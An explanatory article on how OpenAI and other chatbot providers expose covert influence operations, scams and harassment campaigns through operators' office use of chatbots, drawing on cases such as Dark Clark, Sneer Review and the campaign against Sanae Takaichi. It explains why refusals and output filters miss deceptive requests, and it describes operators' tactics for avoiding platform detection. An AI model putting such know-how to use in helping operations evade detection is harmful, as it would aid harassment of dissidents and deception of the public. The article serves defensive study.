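# Detecting covert operations through their administrative use of chatbots

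## Why would office work give a covert operation away?

People who run covert influence campaigns, scams and harassment operations use chatbots such as ChatGPT to write the posts, articles and messages that their targets see. They also use chatbots for office work such as status reports, performance reviews, plans, translations, accounts and sales proposals. The companies that run the chatbots have found that these office requests can expose an operation's staff, methods and targets, sometimes including activity that didn't involve the chatbot. Even a request that looks harmless, such as tidying up a monthly report, can do this. Most of the detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

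In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of Russian users who mainly wanted help writing reports to a superior. The reports dealt with pay, hiring and dismissals at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank in Latin America. Outsiders do not usually decide such matters, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reported that OpenAI's researchers concluded the group probably controlled the center. The center's own employees in Latin America apparently did not know this. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a fictitious person whom the group presented as the center's leader. An investigator who looked only for propaganda would have missed most of what the group did on ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI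 mostly did not see these users create campaign material with its models, although Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, mentions some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

OpenAI is a *provider*, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and can see what users send to it. The people it banned were *operators*, the officials, employees or contractors who carry out a covert operation. Their report-writing was *administrative use*, which means using a chatbot for the work of running an operation (reporting, planning, translating, accounting, recruiting) rather than to produce the material its targets see.

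A *covert influence operation* is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) define it in nearly the same terms, as deceptive efforts to sway the public or steer politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". Under this definition, the content can be true and the people behind it can be domestic. At a public event that OpenAI (2026) hosted in June, its investigators mentioned taking down domestic operations in Rwanda and the Philippines.

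Investigators call a set of accounts a *cluster* when they judge that the same people run them or that they serve the same operation. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters that probably originated in China. A cluster's size is a poor guide to the size of the operation. At the June event, OpenAI's investigators described operations that looked like a dozen people in a room, each with a ChatGPT account, and another in which a single access point produced replies for what seemed to be hundreds of social media accounts.

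### Why refusals and filters miss it

Providers build some defences into the product. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they can add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's output and block whatever breaks the rules. Refusals and filters both rely mainly on the text itself. That is enough when the text is dangerous, as with instructions for making a weapon, but it works badly when the same words are innocent from one person and deceptive from another.

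At OpenAI's June event, Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on its intelligence and investigations team, used two tweets to explain why covert operations are hard to detect from the posts they request. In the first example, an American asks ChatGPT for a tweet expressing his support for one candidate and dislike of another, then posts it from his own account, which Nimmo considers totally fine. In the second, somebody associated with Chinese law enforcement asks for almost exactly the same tweet and a fake account posts it, which is an attempt to interfere in an election. The harm lies in the requester's hidden identity, which is not in the tweet, so the model receives very similar requests in both cases. A provider could block the second tweet by refusing to write any political tweets, but the speakers called that overkill.

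Checking the facts in the tweet would not help much either. Nimmo pointed out that, long before chatbots, the Russian troll farm in St Petersburg mostly posted the kind of opinions that real voters often post, rather than false claims or hate speech.

Paperwork is even harder to catch by its content. A tweet is public, so a social media company or an outside researcher may notice the account that posted it. A status report goes to one or two readers inside the organisation and may contain only a table of completed tasks and a paragraph about staffing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but it edited the same user's status reports on "cyber special operations", from which investigators learned that the campaign had apparently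 gone ahead without its help.

Once a human investigator does read such a report, though, it is worth a good deal more than a tweet. An operator writes a fake post in order to conceal who is behind it. He writes a report for somebody who already knows, and who wants to hear about people, costs, targets and results. The report also covers a whole week or month of work, whatever tools the team used for it, while a request for a tweet gives away one tweet. (Operators exaggerate in their reports too, which is a problem in its own right.)

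### Why secret organisations keep paperwork at all

Some terrorist groups keep detailed records even though they have something to hide. Jacob Shapiro, a political scientist at Princeton, studied why, and his book *The Terrorist's Dilemma* is about the bind this puts them in. *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (Shapiro, 2013) gives a shorter account. Former members of the Red Brigades, an Italian terrorist group of the 1970s and early 1980s, recalled spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks. Leaders of al Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters from 2005 until at least 2010. In the 1990s, al Qaeda's military commander quarrelled with an explosives expert over, among other things, his failure to hand in receipts from a trip with his family. Shapiro also told Princeton Alumni Weekly that al Qaeda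 had detailed job descriptions in those years, and employment contracts that described vacation policies.

Some of this office work is needed for coordination, because once a group reaches a certain size, nobody can remember what every unit is planning. In 1973, a Provisional IRA commander in Belfast required daily reports from his subordinates so that one unit's plans would not conflict with another's.

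Shapiro's explanation is mainly that clandestine groups have what economists call a principal-agent problem. A leader (the principal) cannot do everything himself, so he hands tasks to subordinates (the agents). They may want glory, revenge or an easier life, and he cannot watch them work. A legitimate company has the same problem, but it can take a defaulting supplier to court and deal with an unruly employee through formal legal procedures. A clandestine group can do neither, so its leader has to demand accounts of what people did and what they spent. Each account is a document that an enemy may intercept or seize, so more control means less secrecy.

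So a sensible leader keeps asking for reports until the next one would add more risk than control. That point comes early if he trusts his people, but if he distrusts them or the organisation is large, he will put up with a lot of dangerous paperwork. Getting rid of the paperwork also has drawbacks, as Shapiro's interview with David Ervine, a former bomb maker for the Ulster Volunteer Force, suggests. Ervine said that in the late 1980s the group's leaders had decided that violence no longer served them, but did not dare to punish members who carried on with it. Shapiro notes that the account is self-interested.

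Shapiro also concluded that red tape would keep terrorist groups at the level of a "tolerable nuisance", but within a year Islamic State, a heavily bureaucratic organisation that grew out of al Qaeda in Iraq, had captured Mosul. Paperwork gives an opponent something to find, but whether that harms the organisation depends on who finds it and what they can do next.

The argument about bombers fits people who run fake accounts less well in one respect, because a police bureau can discipline its staff through ordinary channels and need not fear a raid by its own government. But it seems to fit better in another. A leader can learn from the newspapers whether a bomb went off, while a superior in Moscow can't easily tell whether a post changed anyone's mind in Buenos Aires, or even whether the operator spent the afternoon posting. He therefore depends heavily on what the operator tells him, which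 leads to written reports of the work. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) described Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write social media posts and comments, and then to write performance reviews detailing that work for their bosses.

Contractors have a further reason to write things down, since a client who cannot see results will want proof of them before paying. One of the two Chinese clusters that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 posted complaints about American data centres and electricity prices from accounts that posed as Americans. Albert Zhang, another OpenAI investigator, said at OpenAI's event that his team had indications linking the cluster to a private technology company, and that reports users drafted and edited with ChatGPT suggested the company was working for provincial-level government bodies. Some of the cluster's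 tweets had about three views, and Zhang suspected that the viewers were himself, Nimmo checking his work, and the operator making sure the post had gone up. A contractor has to report to its client even when so few people see its posts. Michigan Public reported that a different Chinese operation had ChatGPT produce marketing materials that promoted its work.

Covert operations may also need translation, because they often cross borders and the people in charge may not share a language with their workers. OpenAI found that scammers in "Date Bait", a romance scam that very likely ran from Cambodia and preyed on Indonesian men, asked ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A chatbot is cheap, and using one means the operation doesn't have to pay and trust a human translator.

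The chatbot adds another principal-agent problem. An operator who pastes a draft report into ChatGPT saves himself an hour of dull work, but the organisation bears most of the risk that an investigator will read the draft. His superior receives only the finished report and may never learn how he produced it. Leaders can forbid the practice, but they would have to enforce the ban on people whom, by Shapiro's argument, they cannot watch.

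### Paper trails before chatbots

Outsiders were learning about influence and hacking operations from internal paperwork well before operators had chatbots to help with it.

In February 2018 a US grand jury indicted the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, along with two other companies and 13 people, for interfering in American politics. Prosecutors drew on budgets and staff reviews. They alleged that by September 2016 the monthly budget for the wider project had passed 73 million roubles, then more than 1.25 million dollars. They also quoted an internal review of one of the agency's fake American Facebook groups, which rebuked the employee in charge of the group for publishing too few posts critical of Hillary Clinton. In giving ordinary feedback about a missed target, the reviewer had put in writing what the agency wanted its staff to post.

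I-Soon was a Shanghai company that sold hacking services to Chinese police and security agencies. In February 2024 an unknown person posted several hundred of its files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The files were contracts, product brochures, and chat logs in which employees complained about their pay. One brochure advertised a system for taking over and controlling Twitter accounts. Researchers could work out from the contracts and chats who the customers were and which foreign organizations the company claimed to have broken into.

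The Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm, worked on the campaign researchers call Doppelganger, which copied the websites of Western newspapers and filled the copies with pro-Russian articles. In September 2024, a group of European news organisations reported on a large leak of the agency's internal documents. These included project proposals, planning papers and running tallies of output, the sort of documents an agency prepares for a client, in this case the Russian presidential administration.

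A more recent leak concerns Politology, a Russian influence network that grew out of the operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group. In *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, Lautman (2026) reports that journalists learned from the network's internal documents in February 2026 that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken it over. In July, other researchers found invoices for the network's subscriptions to ChatGPT and to Claude, the chatbot of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Dark Clark's operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and took credit for some of its known stunts, but OpenAI could not establish whether one organisation was behind both.

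These older exposures required a prosecutor or a leaker. With a hosted chatbot, the operator himself gives a copy of his paperwork to an outside company that employs investigators. Nimmo made much the same point at OpenAI's event, saying that operators who used AI to fix their bad English had not thought through that they were "showing up on the radar of another investigative team". But these records are less complete than a leak can be, since a leak can contain a company's whole archive, including both sides of a correspondence. The provider has only the fragments that somebody chose to paste in, often as drafts, and may never see the superior's reply.

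### What the public record contains

OpenAI began its public threat reporting in February 2024. Nimmo recalled at OpenAI's event that people were then speculating a great deal about how hostile groups might use AI but had no real information about how they were using it. A report in May 2024 covered OpenAI's disruption of five covert influence operations in three months. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) lists two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, and says that they used AI primarily to generate text such as posts and comments. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) set out ten cases, four of them probably Chinese in origin, and by then the performance reviews were making the news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) put the total so far at more than 40 networks.

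Two larger totals followed in 2026. In June, Chris Nicholson, the host of OpenAI's event, spoke of 61 "misuse operations" over more than two years. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI referred to the 30 covert influence operations it had exposed in two and a half years. The 61 appears to cover every kind of misuse in the company's reports, including scams and hacking. The 30 covers only influence operations and runs four months later, so the ratio between the two totals isn't meaningful. Neither figure measures how many operations used a chatbot for paperwork.

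OpenAI also rates how far an influence operation spreads, using the *Breakout Scale*, which Nimmo devised before he joined the company and published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. It has six steps:

1. The operation stays on one platform and within one community.
2. It reaches several platforms, or several communities on one platform, but not both.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
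4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It provokes a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it carries a call to violence.

OpenAI rated none of the five operations of May 2024 above 2. *OpenAI and Meta Push Back Against Covert Influence Ops* quotes OpenAI's definition of a 2 as "activity on multiple platforms, but no breakout to authentic audiences". Few operations have rated higher since. OpenAI gave Dark Clark a 5, the first 5 it has given. Dark Clark's fabrications had drawn fact-checks and official denials. Johnson writes that the Bolivian government had to deny a story about cutting off the water supply to La Paz after a fake recording of a water company employee circulated. OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation on the same day and rated it 4 for the articles it placed in real outlets under false names and 2 for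 its social media comments.

The scale measures reach, which depends on much besides the text. Nimmo told OpenAI's audience about a batch of tweets that a Russian operator had generated with a single prompt. One got 155,000 views after it was posted by an account with 800,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 800 followers. Understanding an operation therefore requires knowing what accounts, outlets and people it can use, and operators discuss these in their paperwork.

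All of this evidence comes from a selective sample. An operation enters the record only if its staff used a monitored service, the provider noticed them, and the provider then chose to publish. Nimmo called it "our little slice of the AI world". Providers can also have a commercial stake in what they publish. The June 2026 report concerned foreign interference in the American debate over AI data centres, in which OpenAI has an obvious commercial stake, though Zhang said that criticism of data centres was much older than the operation and that he did not want to overstate the operation's effect.

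The published cases probably also make administrative use look more common than it is, because paperwork gives operators away. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 operations use a provider's chatbot and 20 of them use it for paperwork. If the provider catches half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80, it will catch 18 operations, 10 of which used the chatbot for paperwork. A reader of the published cases would conclude that more than half of operations use it that way, when the true figure is a fifth. Nobody outside the providers can correct for this, because nobody knows the real detection rates. The calculation also leaves out any operation that runs its models entirely on its own machines.

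## What have operators' reports to their superiors revealed?

The fullest published example of a covert operation's paperwork comes from one ChatGPT account, whose user had ties to Chinese law enforcement and was described by OpenAI in February 2026. The paperwork included status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against the Chinese government's opponents at home and abroad. The reports covered work that many other people had done, mostly with tools other than ChatGPT.

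A report like this is harder to check than a fake post. Investigators can search the internet for the text of a post generated with ChatGPT and see which accounts published it, but when an operator only describes a campaign, they have to check the description against material that anyone can find online. This is called *open-source corroboration*. A match is stronger evidence if the detail is rare, and weaker if the user could have read about it in the news.

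### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became her country's first female prime minister later that month. Takaichi had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan had six parts:

1. Post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi.
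2. Attack her position on immigration, partly by sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts that posed as foreign residents.
3. Use fake accounts and local internet users to complain about the cost of living.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Stir up anger about American tariffs.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which was already under way. The report's five main topics matched the first five parts of the plan, but Inner Mongolia was no longer included. In the report, the user also claimed that the operators had asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags.

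One of these hashtags, which translates roughly as "right-wing symbiont", was distinctive enough to search for. OpenAI's investigators found it in a small number of posts, starting in late October, on X, the Japanese art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot. Most of the accounts were new, and they posted the hashtag with memes on the topics in the user's report. One meme was a doctored photograph that showed Takaichi with the head of a Japanese nationalist group. Another was a complaint that American beef had taken half of Japan's market.

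In November the investigators noticed a second hashtag with the same meaning but in more natural Japanese. The accounts using it posted the same memes. A YouTube channel created on 27 October had posted two versions of one video, one under each hashtag. OpenAI took this as a sign that the same operators had updated their wording.

The hashtag is the best corroboration in the case. A Japanese speaker would be unlikely to come up with the clumsy first version by chance. The user is also unlikely to have found it by browsing, because hardly anyone saw the posts. By 28 November, none of the YouTube channel's versions of the video had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. So the user very probably had inside knowledge of the campaign. The hashtag doesn't show who employed the campaign's operators, so OpenAI needed other links to establish that.

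One link between the Japanese campaign and the user's other requests was an X account that posted the hashtag in five tweets on 19 November. Before that day, the account had been active only for a few days in January 2025, when it replied nine times to a post by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li". Li's post quoted a study by the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, and the replies insulted both of them. The user's other requests had described campaigns against Li and against Safeguard Defenders.

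### An exhibition hall and a false obituary

A second link was a website that the user claimed "cyber special operations" teams had built to put psychological pressure on more than 20 dissidents by publishing sensitive personal information about them. The user called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which OpenAI recognised as the logo of a site called revealscum. OpenAI had exposed that site in May 2024 and connected it to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network of fake accounts. In August 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook, had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.

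This match matters most for *attribution*, a judgement about who is behind an operation, made with a stated degree of confidence. It connects the user's reports to a network that another company had already traced to the same part of the Chinese state. But the site and its logo had been public for well over a year, so an outsider could have known about them too. The website and the hashtag are stronger evidence together than either is alone, because the website points to an institution and the hashtag is hard to explain without inside knowledge.

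The user also described a hoax in which operators supposedly made a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, then posted them in bulk to convince people that he was dead. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in October 2023 that fake obituaries and gravestones for Jie spread on the Chinese internet that August. OpenAI's investigators found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", created in July 2023, that had tweeted an obituary on 24 August. The date and content fit, but OpenAI said it could not directly attribute the account to any particular operation. Somebody certainly carried out the hoax, but because the news had covered it, the user's knowledge of it is weak evidence that the user's colleagues were responsible.

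In another case, the user claimed that operators had used X's complaint procedures against a critic called Hui Bo, and that X had restricted his account as a result. The user also claimed that they had created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people searching for Hui would find those instead. On 29 November 2025, OpenAI's investigators saw that X had restricted Hui's account and that a search for his name brought up several impostor accounts. They could not see whether anyone had filed the complaints, or whether X had acted because of them.

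The user described a smear campaign that tied three dissidents to a sex scandal, so the investigators searched for the three names together. They found posts on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr and other sites, dating back to about mid-2023, that always named the same three people in the same lurid style. This test is weaker than the hashtag test because other people could have had reasons to name the three together, but the repetition across so many sites makes a coordinated campaign more likely.

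### How large the operation claimed to be

According to the user's reports, 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence operations, and other provinces had equivalent teams. They used thousands of accounts and were active on more than 300 foreign platforms and on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat. OpenAI counted references in the reports to more than 100 tactics, ranging from flooding a conversation with irrelevant posts to harassing a dissident's family.

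The results look small by comparison. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments. This figure is unflattering, which is some reason to believe it, although the user may have presented the 150 as a success. OpenAI also looked for the anti-Takaichi posts and found that most had no engagement, which agrees with this figure. However, the user reported that platforms had taken down almost 200 of that campaign's accounts within days, so OpenAI probably saw only the posts that were left.

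A good deal of what the user wrote remained unverified:

- The numbers of staff, accounts and platforms come only from the user. When OpenAI writes of "at least hundreds of staff", it is relying on these reports.
- The user claimed that operators had posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law.
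- According to a Chinese security official whom the user quoted, operators had faked papers from an American county court and sent them to a social media platform to get content removed. By the official's own account, they never saw the attempt through.
- The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another case, plain-clothes officers had supposedly put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photographs of them online as if other people had made them.
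- The user claimed that over 50 fake accounts had harassed a pro-Taiwan account on X, including with terrorist images sent by private message.
- The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less, or given up entirely, because of the harassment. The pro-Taiwan account, Li's and Hui's were all still active on 30 November 2025.
- The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines.

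OpenAI explained that only the platforms hold the evidence for some of these claims, while others concern events offline. The worst allegations are therefore among the hardest to check. A visit from a man pretending to be an immigration officer, unlike a hashtag, usually leaves no public trace.

In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake social media accounts to harass and threaten dissidents abroad, and of breaking into their online meetings. The charges make it more plausible that Chinese police would do the things the user described. They do not confirm any of the incidents on the list, and someone who had read the charges could have written a convincing imitation.

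### Dark Clark: a Russian operation seen through its reports

The operators of Dark Clark, the Russian operation in Latin America, mainly wanted help with their reports, so OpenAI usually had no generated posts to search for. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, has separate sections on internal reporting for Dark Clark and for the Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed the same day.

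The operators described one scheme in Peru in particular detail. Bot Mutiny recounts that in May 2026 they claimed to have emailed schools from a fake address that appeared to belong to the Regional Directorate of Education in Lima. The email told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose followers massacred Polish civilians. Lautman writes that, according to the operators' reports, some schools complied and sent back photographs. The operators claimed that they then placed stories in the Peruvian and Polish press accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism in Latin America.

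OpenAI found matching stories in both countries' media, and some of the stories included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. This confirms the last stage of the scheme, but the earlier stages, including the email, the school events and the photographs, are known mainly from what the operators told their superior. The stories cannot be used to establish whether the events took place, because the operators said they had planted the stories.

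Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the operators' updates to their bosses shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A reader in Lima or Warsaw who saw only the published story about Ukrainian nationalism in Peruvian schools would have had no particular reason to think of Russia.

The Social Research Center, the supposed think tank that the operators appeared to control, presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. This was an odd subject for an operation that spent much of its effort attacking Ukraine. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published by the center. Much of this was apparently original research, and Antoniuk reports that the local employees carried it out in good faith. The operators hired, paid and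 directed these researchers under the name Mia Clark.

The reports to the superior revealed the Russian control. An expert who read all 60 articles looking for Russian propaganda might have found very little, and interviewing the staff might not have helped either.

Dark Clark's rating of 5 on the Breakout Scale needs evidence from outside the reports, because the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Public reactions, such as the Polish politician's response and the official denials, can supply that evidence. The operators also claimed two stunts that researchers had already linked to Politology, the Russian network once tied to Prigozhin: a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. The two operations may belong to one organisation, or Dark Clark's operators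 may have wanted to impress their boss with somebody else's work.

### Sneer Review: a performance review beside the posts it described

In an earlier case, from June 2025, OpenAI detected a set of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese in origin, that were being used to generate social media comments in bulk. During the investigation, it noticed that the operators were also using the accounts to draft internal performance reviews. OpenAI named the operation "Sneer Review", partly after its attacks on *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of critical comments about the game, then a long article claiming that it had faced a widespread backlash.

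Much of the operators' other work involved making conversations look busier than they were. One account, often created only for this purpose, would post a comment on X or TikTok, and other accounts would reply. In one case the operators published a smear video about Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in the province of Balochistan. OpenAI saw them generate 220 comments for the video, which displayed 199 on TikTok. They also wrote comments both for and against the closure of the US Agency for International Development.

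The performance review described in detail how the operators had set up and run the network. It included timelines, the platforms they targeted and the tasks needed to maintain the accounts, starting with instructions to log in to each one and check its activity. These details are useful to investigators, who can compare each one with what the accounts did. OpenAI wrote that the behaviour it observed across the network "closely mirrored the procedures described in this review".

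That match is stronger than the one involving the obituary of Jie Lijian, because investigators could see the same set of ChatGPT accounts produce both the comments and the review. They could also find many of the comments online word for word. But OpenAI's report neither reproduces the review nor compares it with the posts point by point, so outsiders cannot check how "closely" the two match.

The paperwork revealed less about who employed the operators. One user said in a prompt that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence for this. Another document was an essay, in the style of an official public security paper, on how members of the police and related bodies should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi Jinping's teachings on the rule of law. The Propaganda Department belongs to the Communist Party and is separate from the police, so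 the two clues point to different employers. The users may have worked for different bodies, or one of them may have been helping someone else with the essay. OpenAI said only that the activity was likely of Chinese origin.

The operation seems to have been at an early stage. Its two TikTok videos had about 25,000 likes between them, and tweets by its main account typically got around 10,000 views. OpenAI placed it at the low end of step 3 on the Breakout Scale, provided those figures were authentic, and said it would lower the rating if more evidence emerged that they were not. The published description mentions no results from the review, so the review does not help settle the question.

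### Data Center Bandwagon: work reports and a hidden client

The operators in "Data Center Bandwagon", the Chinese campaign against American data centres that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, based many of their posts on real news. They used an article from a real regional newspaper when they asked ChatGPT for comic strips about prices in a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power companies to have enough supply ready for peak demand. Accounts posing as Americans then posted comments and images on X, next to links to real news stories, arguing that ordinary households were paying for AI's electricity. One of the hashtags was #datacentersuccess, which seems at odds with the campaign's message.

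The same users also targeted Chinese people living abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Teacher Li, whom the "cyber special operations" user had also described as a target, but it refused to write personal attacks on him. In another scheme, they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They wrote to a YouTuber under these identities, hoping to get a former Chinese police officer who now lives in America to talk about the country's failings. OpenAI said this tactic appeared to be new.

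The same operators posted about American electricity bills and a Chinese dissident. OpenAI judged that they were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company, working for provincial-level government clients. That would explain the mix of topics, since such a team would post about whatever its clients wanted. An outsider who came across both sets of posts might have attributed them to two separate operations.

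The users asked ChatGPT to write and edit work reports, and they uploaded a separate report on their aims and strategy for influencing public opinion. OpenAI used reports of this kind to identify the type of client, but its published account does not name the company or any client, or quote the passages behind its conclusion. OpenAI calls this conclusion "likely", and readers cannot check that judgment themselves, though OpenAI's commercial interest in the debate gives them a reason to want to.

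The published report gives more detail about the team's plans. In one document, which dealt only with Facebook, the users discussed how to build believable, lasting personas, reach new audiences through ordinary posts and paid advertising, and, at some length, keep the platform from recognising and removing their accounts. But the example posts that OpenAI published from this campaign are from X, so the Facebook document is better evidence of what the team wanted to do than of what it had done.

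### What the posts could not have shown

The user's reports indicate that a province might employ 300 people to do such work, though outsiders cannot confirm the number. The anti-Takaichi YouTube channel contains no hint of this. It had a few versions of one video with almost no viewers, and a researcher who found it without OpenAI's help might reasonably have guessed that one person with a grudge had made them. Paperwork can also show what the staff do all day. Sneer Review's operators had to log in and check each account, and Dark Clark's operators had to manage a think tank's payroll.

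Reports are less reliable for identifying clients. Posts hide the client on purpose, but a report may also omit the client because the writer and reader both know who it is. OpenAI read many of Dark Clark's reports to a superior and still does not know who the superior was. The Iranian operation exposed on the same day also drafted internal reports, but OpenAI could say only that it looked like a commercial influence campaign for hire. The users behind "Tech and Tariffs", the other Chinese cluster in the June 2026 report, edited work reports and used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. Data Center Bandwagon is the only one of these four operations for which OpenAI felt able to describe both the contractor and the type of client.

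The posts and the user's internal documents differ most clearly in what they reveal about intentions. To a Japanese reader, the meme about American beef would look like a complaint about trade. In the user's plan, such material was meant to draw attention to Japan's relations with America and away from its relations with China. The original grievance, Takaichi's criticism of conditions in Inner Mongolia, does not appear in the status report or in any of the posts that OpenAI described. An analyst who had only the posts would have struggled to work out why the campaign began.

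The same user's reports explained the purpose of some accounts on Bluesky, a social network that competes with X. OpenAI's investigators found five accounts there that appeared to impersonate Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024, along with smaller batches that copied other dissidents. The user wrote that the aim was to get there first, in case the dissidents decided to use Bluesky. Somebody who saw only the profiles might think they were meant to trick Hui's followers.

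The reports also led OpenAI to activity that had not involved its models, though how much they added varied by case. In Sneer Review, OpenAI could already see the operators generate most of the comments, so their review mainly explained work it knew about. In the Takaichi campaign, OpenAI had seen only a refused request and would have had no reason to look for the hashtag without the later status report. None of the anti-Takaichi posts it then found appeared to come from its models. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons, four of them labelled as AI-generated, so the operators had apparently used another company's model or one of their own.

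## What have translation, accounting, sales and recruitment requests revealed?

Operators also use chatbots to translate messages, keep accounts, write proposals and find recruits. These requests usually reveal less about what an operation has done than a status report does, but they can include details missing from status reports, such as the names of victims or the price of a campaign. Most look nearly the same as innocent requests.

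### Translation

Date Bait, a romance scam that preyed on Indonesian men, needed many staff. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating and escort service called Klub Romantis, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, a messaging app, where a "mentor" pressed them to pay for a series of "missions". OpenAI wrote that the scam fitted public reporting on Chinese-led scam operations in Cambodia. The messages that ChatGPT translated between supervisors and workers support this, because they indicate that the people in charge spoke Chinese, which victims had no way of learning.

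A Chinese-owned hotel in Jakarta might need the same service every day. A supervisor's message asking why the evening shift started late would look the same whether it came from the hotel or the scam.

Translation requests also connected people on different continents in "Trolling Stone", an operation that defended Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentina had arrested as an alleged cult leader, and attacked the Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* for its coverage of him. The ChatGPT accounts very likely belonged to people in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with others probably in Argentina and Kazakhstan. The user in Pakistan, whom OpenAI connected to a for-hire business, pasted in instructions and asked for help carrying them out. Each fake account had to post 20 times a day, and somebody wanted daily progress updates. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate another set of instructions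 into English, apparently for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. These covered the number of posts per day and how to make the fake accounts look convincing.

The two requests suggest that Russian speakers were giving the orders and that a contractor in Pakistan was carrying out some of them. Public evidence supports the link between the places but doesn't show who was in charge. The operation's Facebook pages posed as Argentinian news outlets, and Facebook's settings listed people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan as managers of the pages.

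Marketing agencies routinely send posting schedules to freelancers abroad and ask for daily updates. The instructions in Trolling Stone differ mainly because they were for fake accounts. If the writer had called them "brand accounts", an investigator would have had much less evidence.

"No Bell", which OpenAI began investigating after a lead from Meta, involved a single ChatGPT account, probably in Russia. The user wrote articles and social media posts about African politics, including an article that recommended Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT this was meant to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that Godsin exists, and his photograph also appeared on an old profile of a law student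 in St Petersburg.

The user in No Bell mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions, including edits and detailed feedback on some of the articles, and attributed them to a manager. OpenAI learned from these notes that the user had a Russian-speaking boss who read drafts closely, but not whom the boss worked for. A freelance journalist with a foreign editor would paste in the same kind of notes. They mattered in this case because investigators could connect the account to an author who seems to be invented.

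A smaller example comes from "Helgoland Bite", an apparently Russian operation aimed at the 2025 German election. Besides writing posts, its users asked ChatGPT to translate short texts, which read like chat messages, from Russian into German. Some discussed when to post, and others mentioned payments. OpenAI does not say who received them. They may have gone to a German-speaking helper, but a Russian living in Berlin might also need help with a message about an ordinary payment.

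### Accounting

The Date Bait scammers had ChatGPT generate daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, their term for the last and largest payment they expected to extract. OpenAI published a translated excerpt with the personal details removed. It lists each victim's identity and status, the staff assigned to him and his value in Indonesian rupiah. The scammers also used ChatGPT to analyse financial accounts and to track the performance of departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team".

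The scam's advertisements show an investigator how the scammers find people. Its accounts are more useful because only they show whom the scammers have found and how far they have got with each person.

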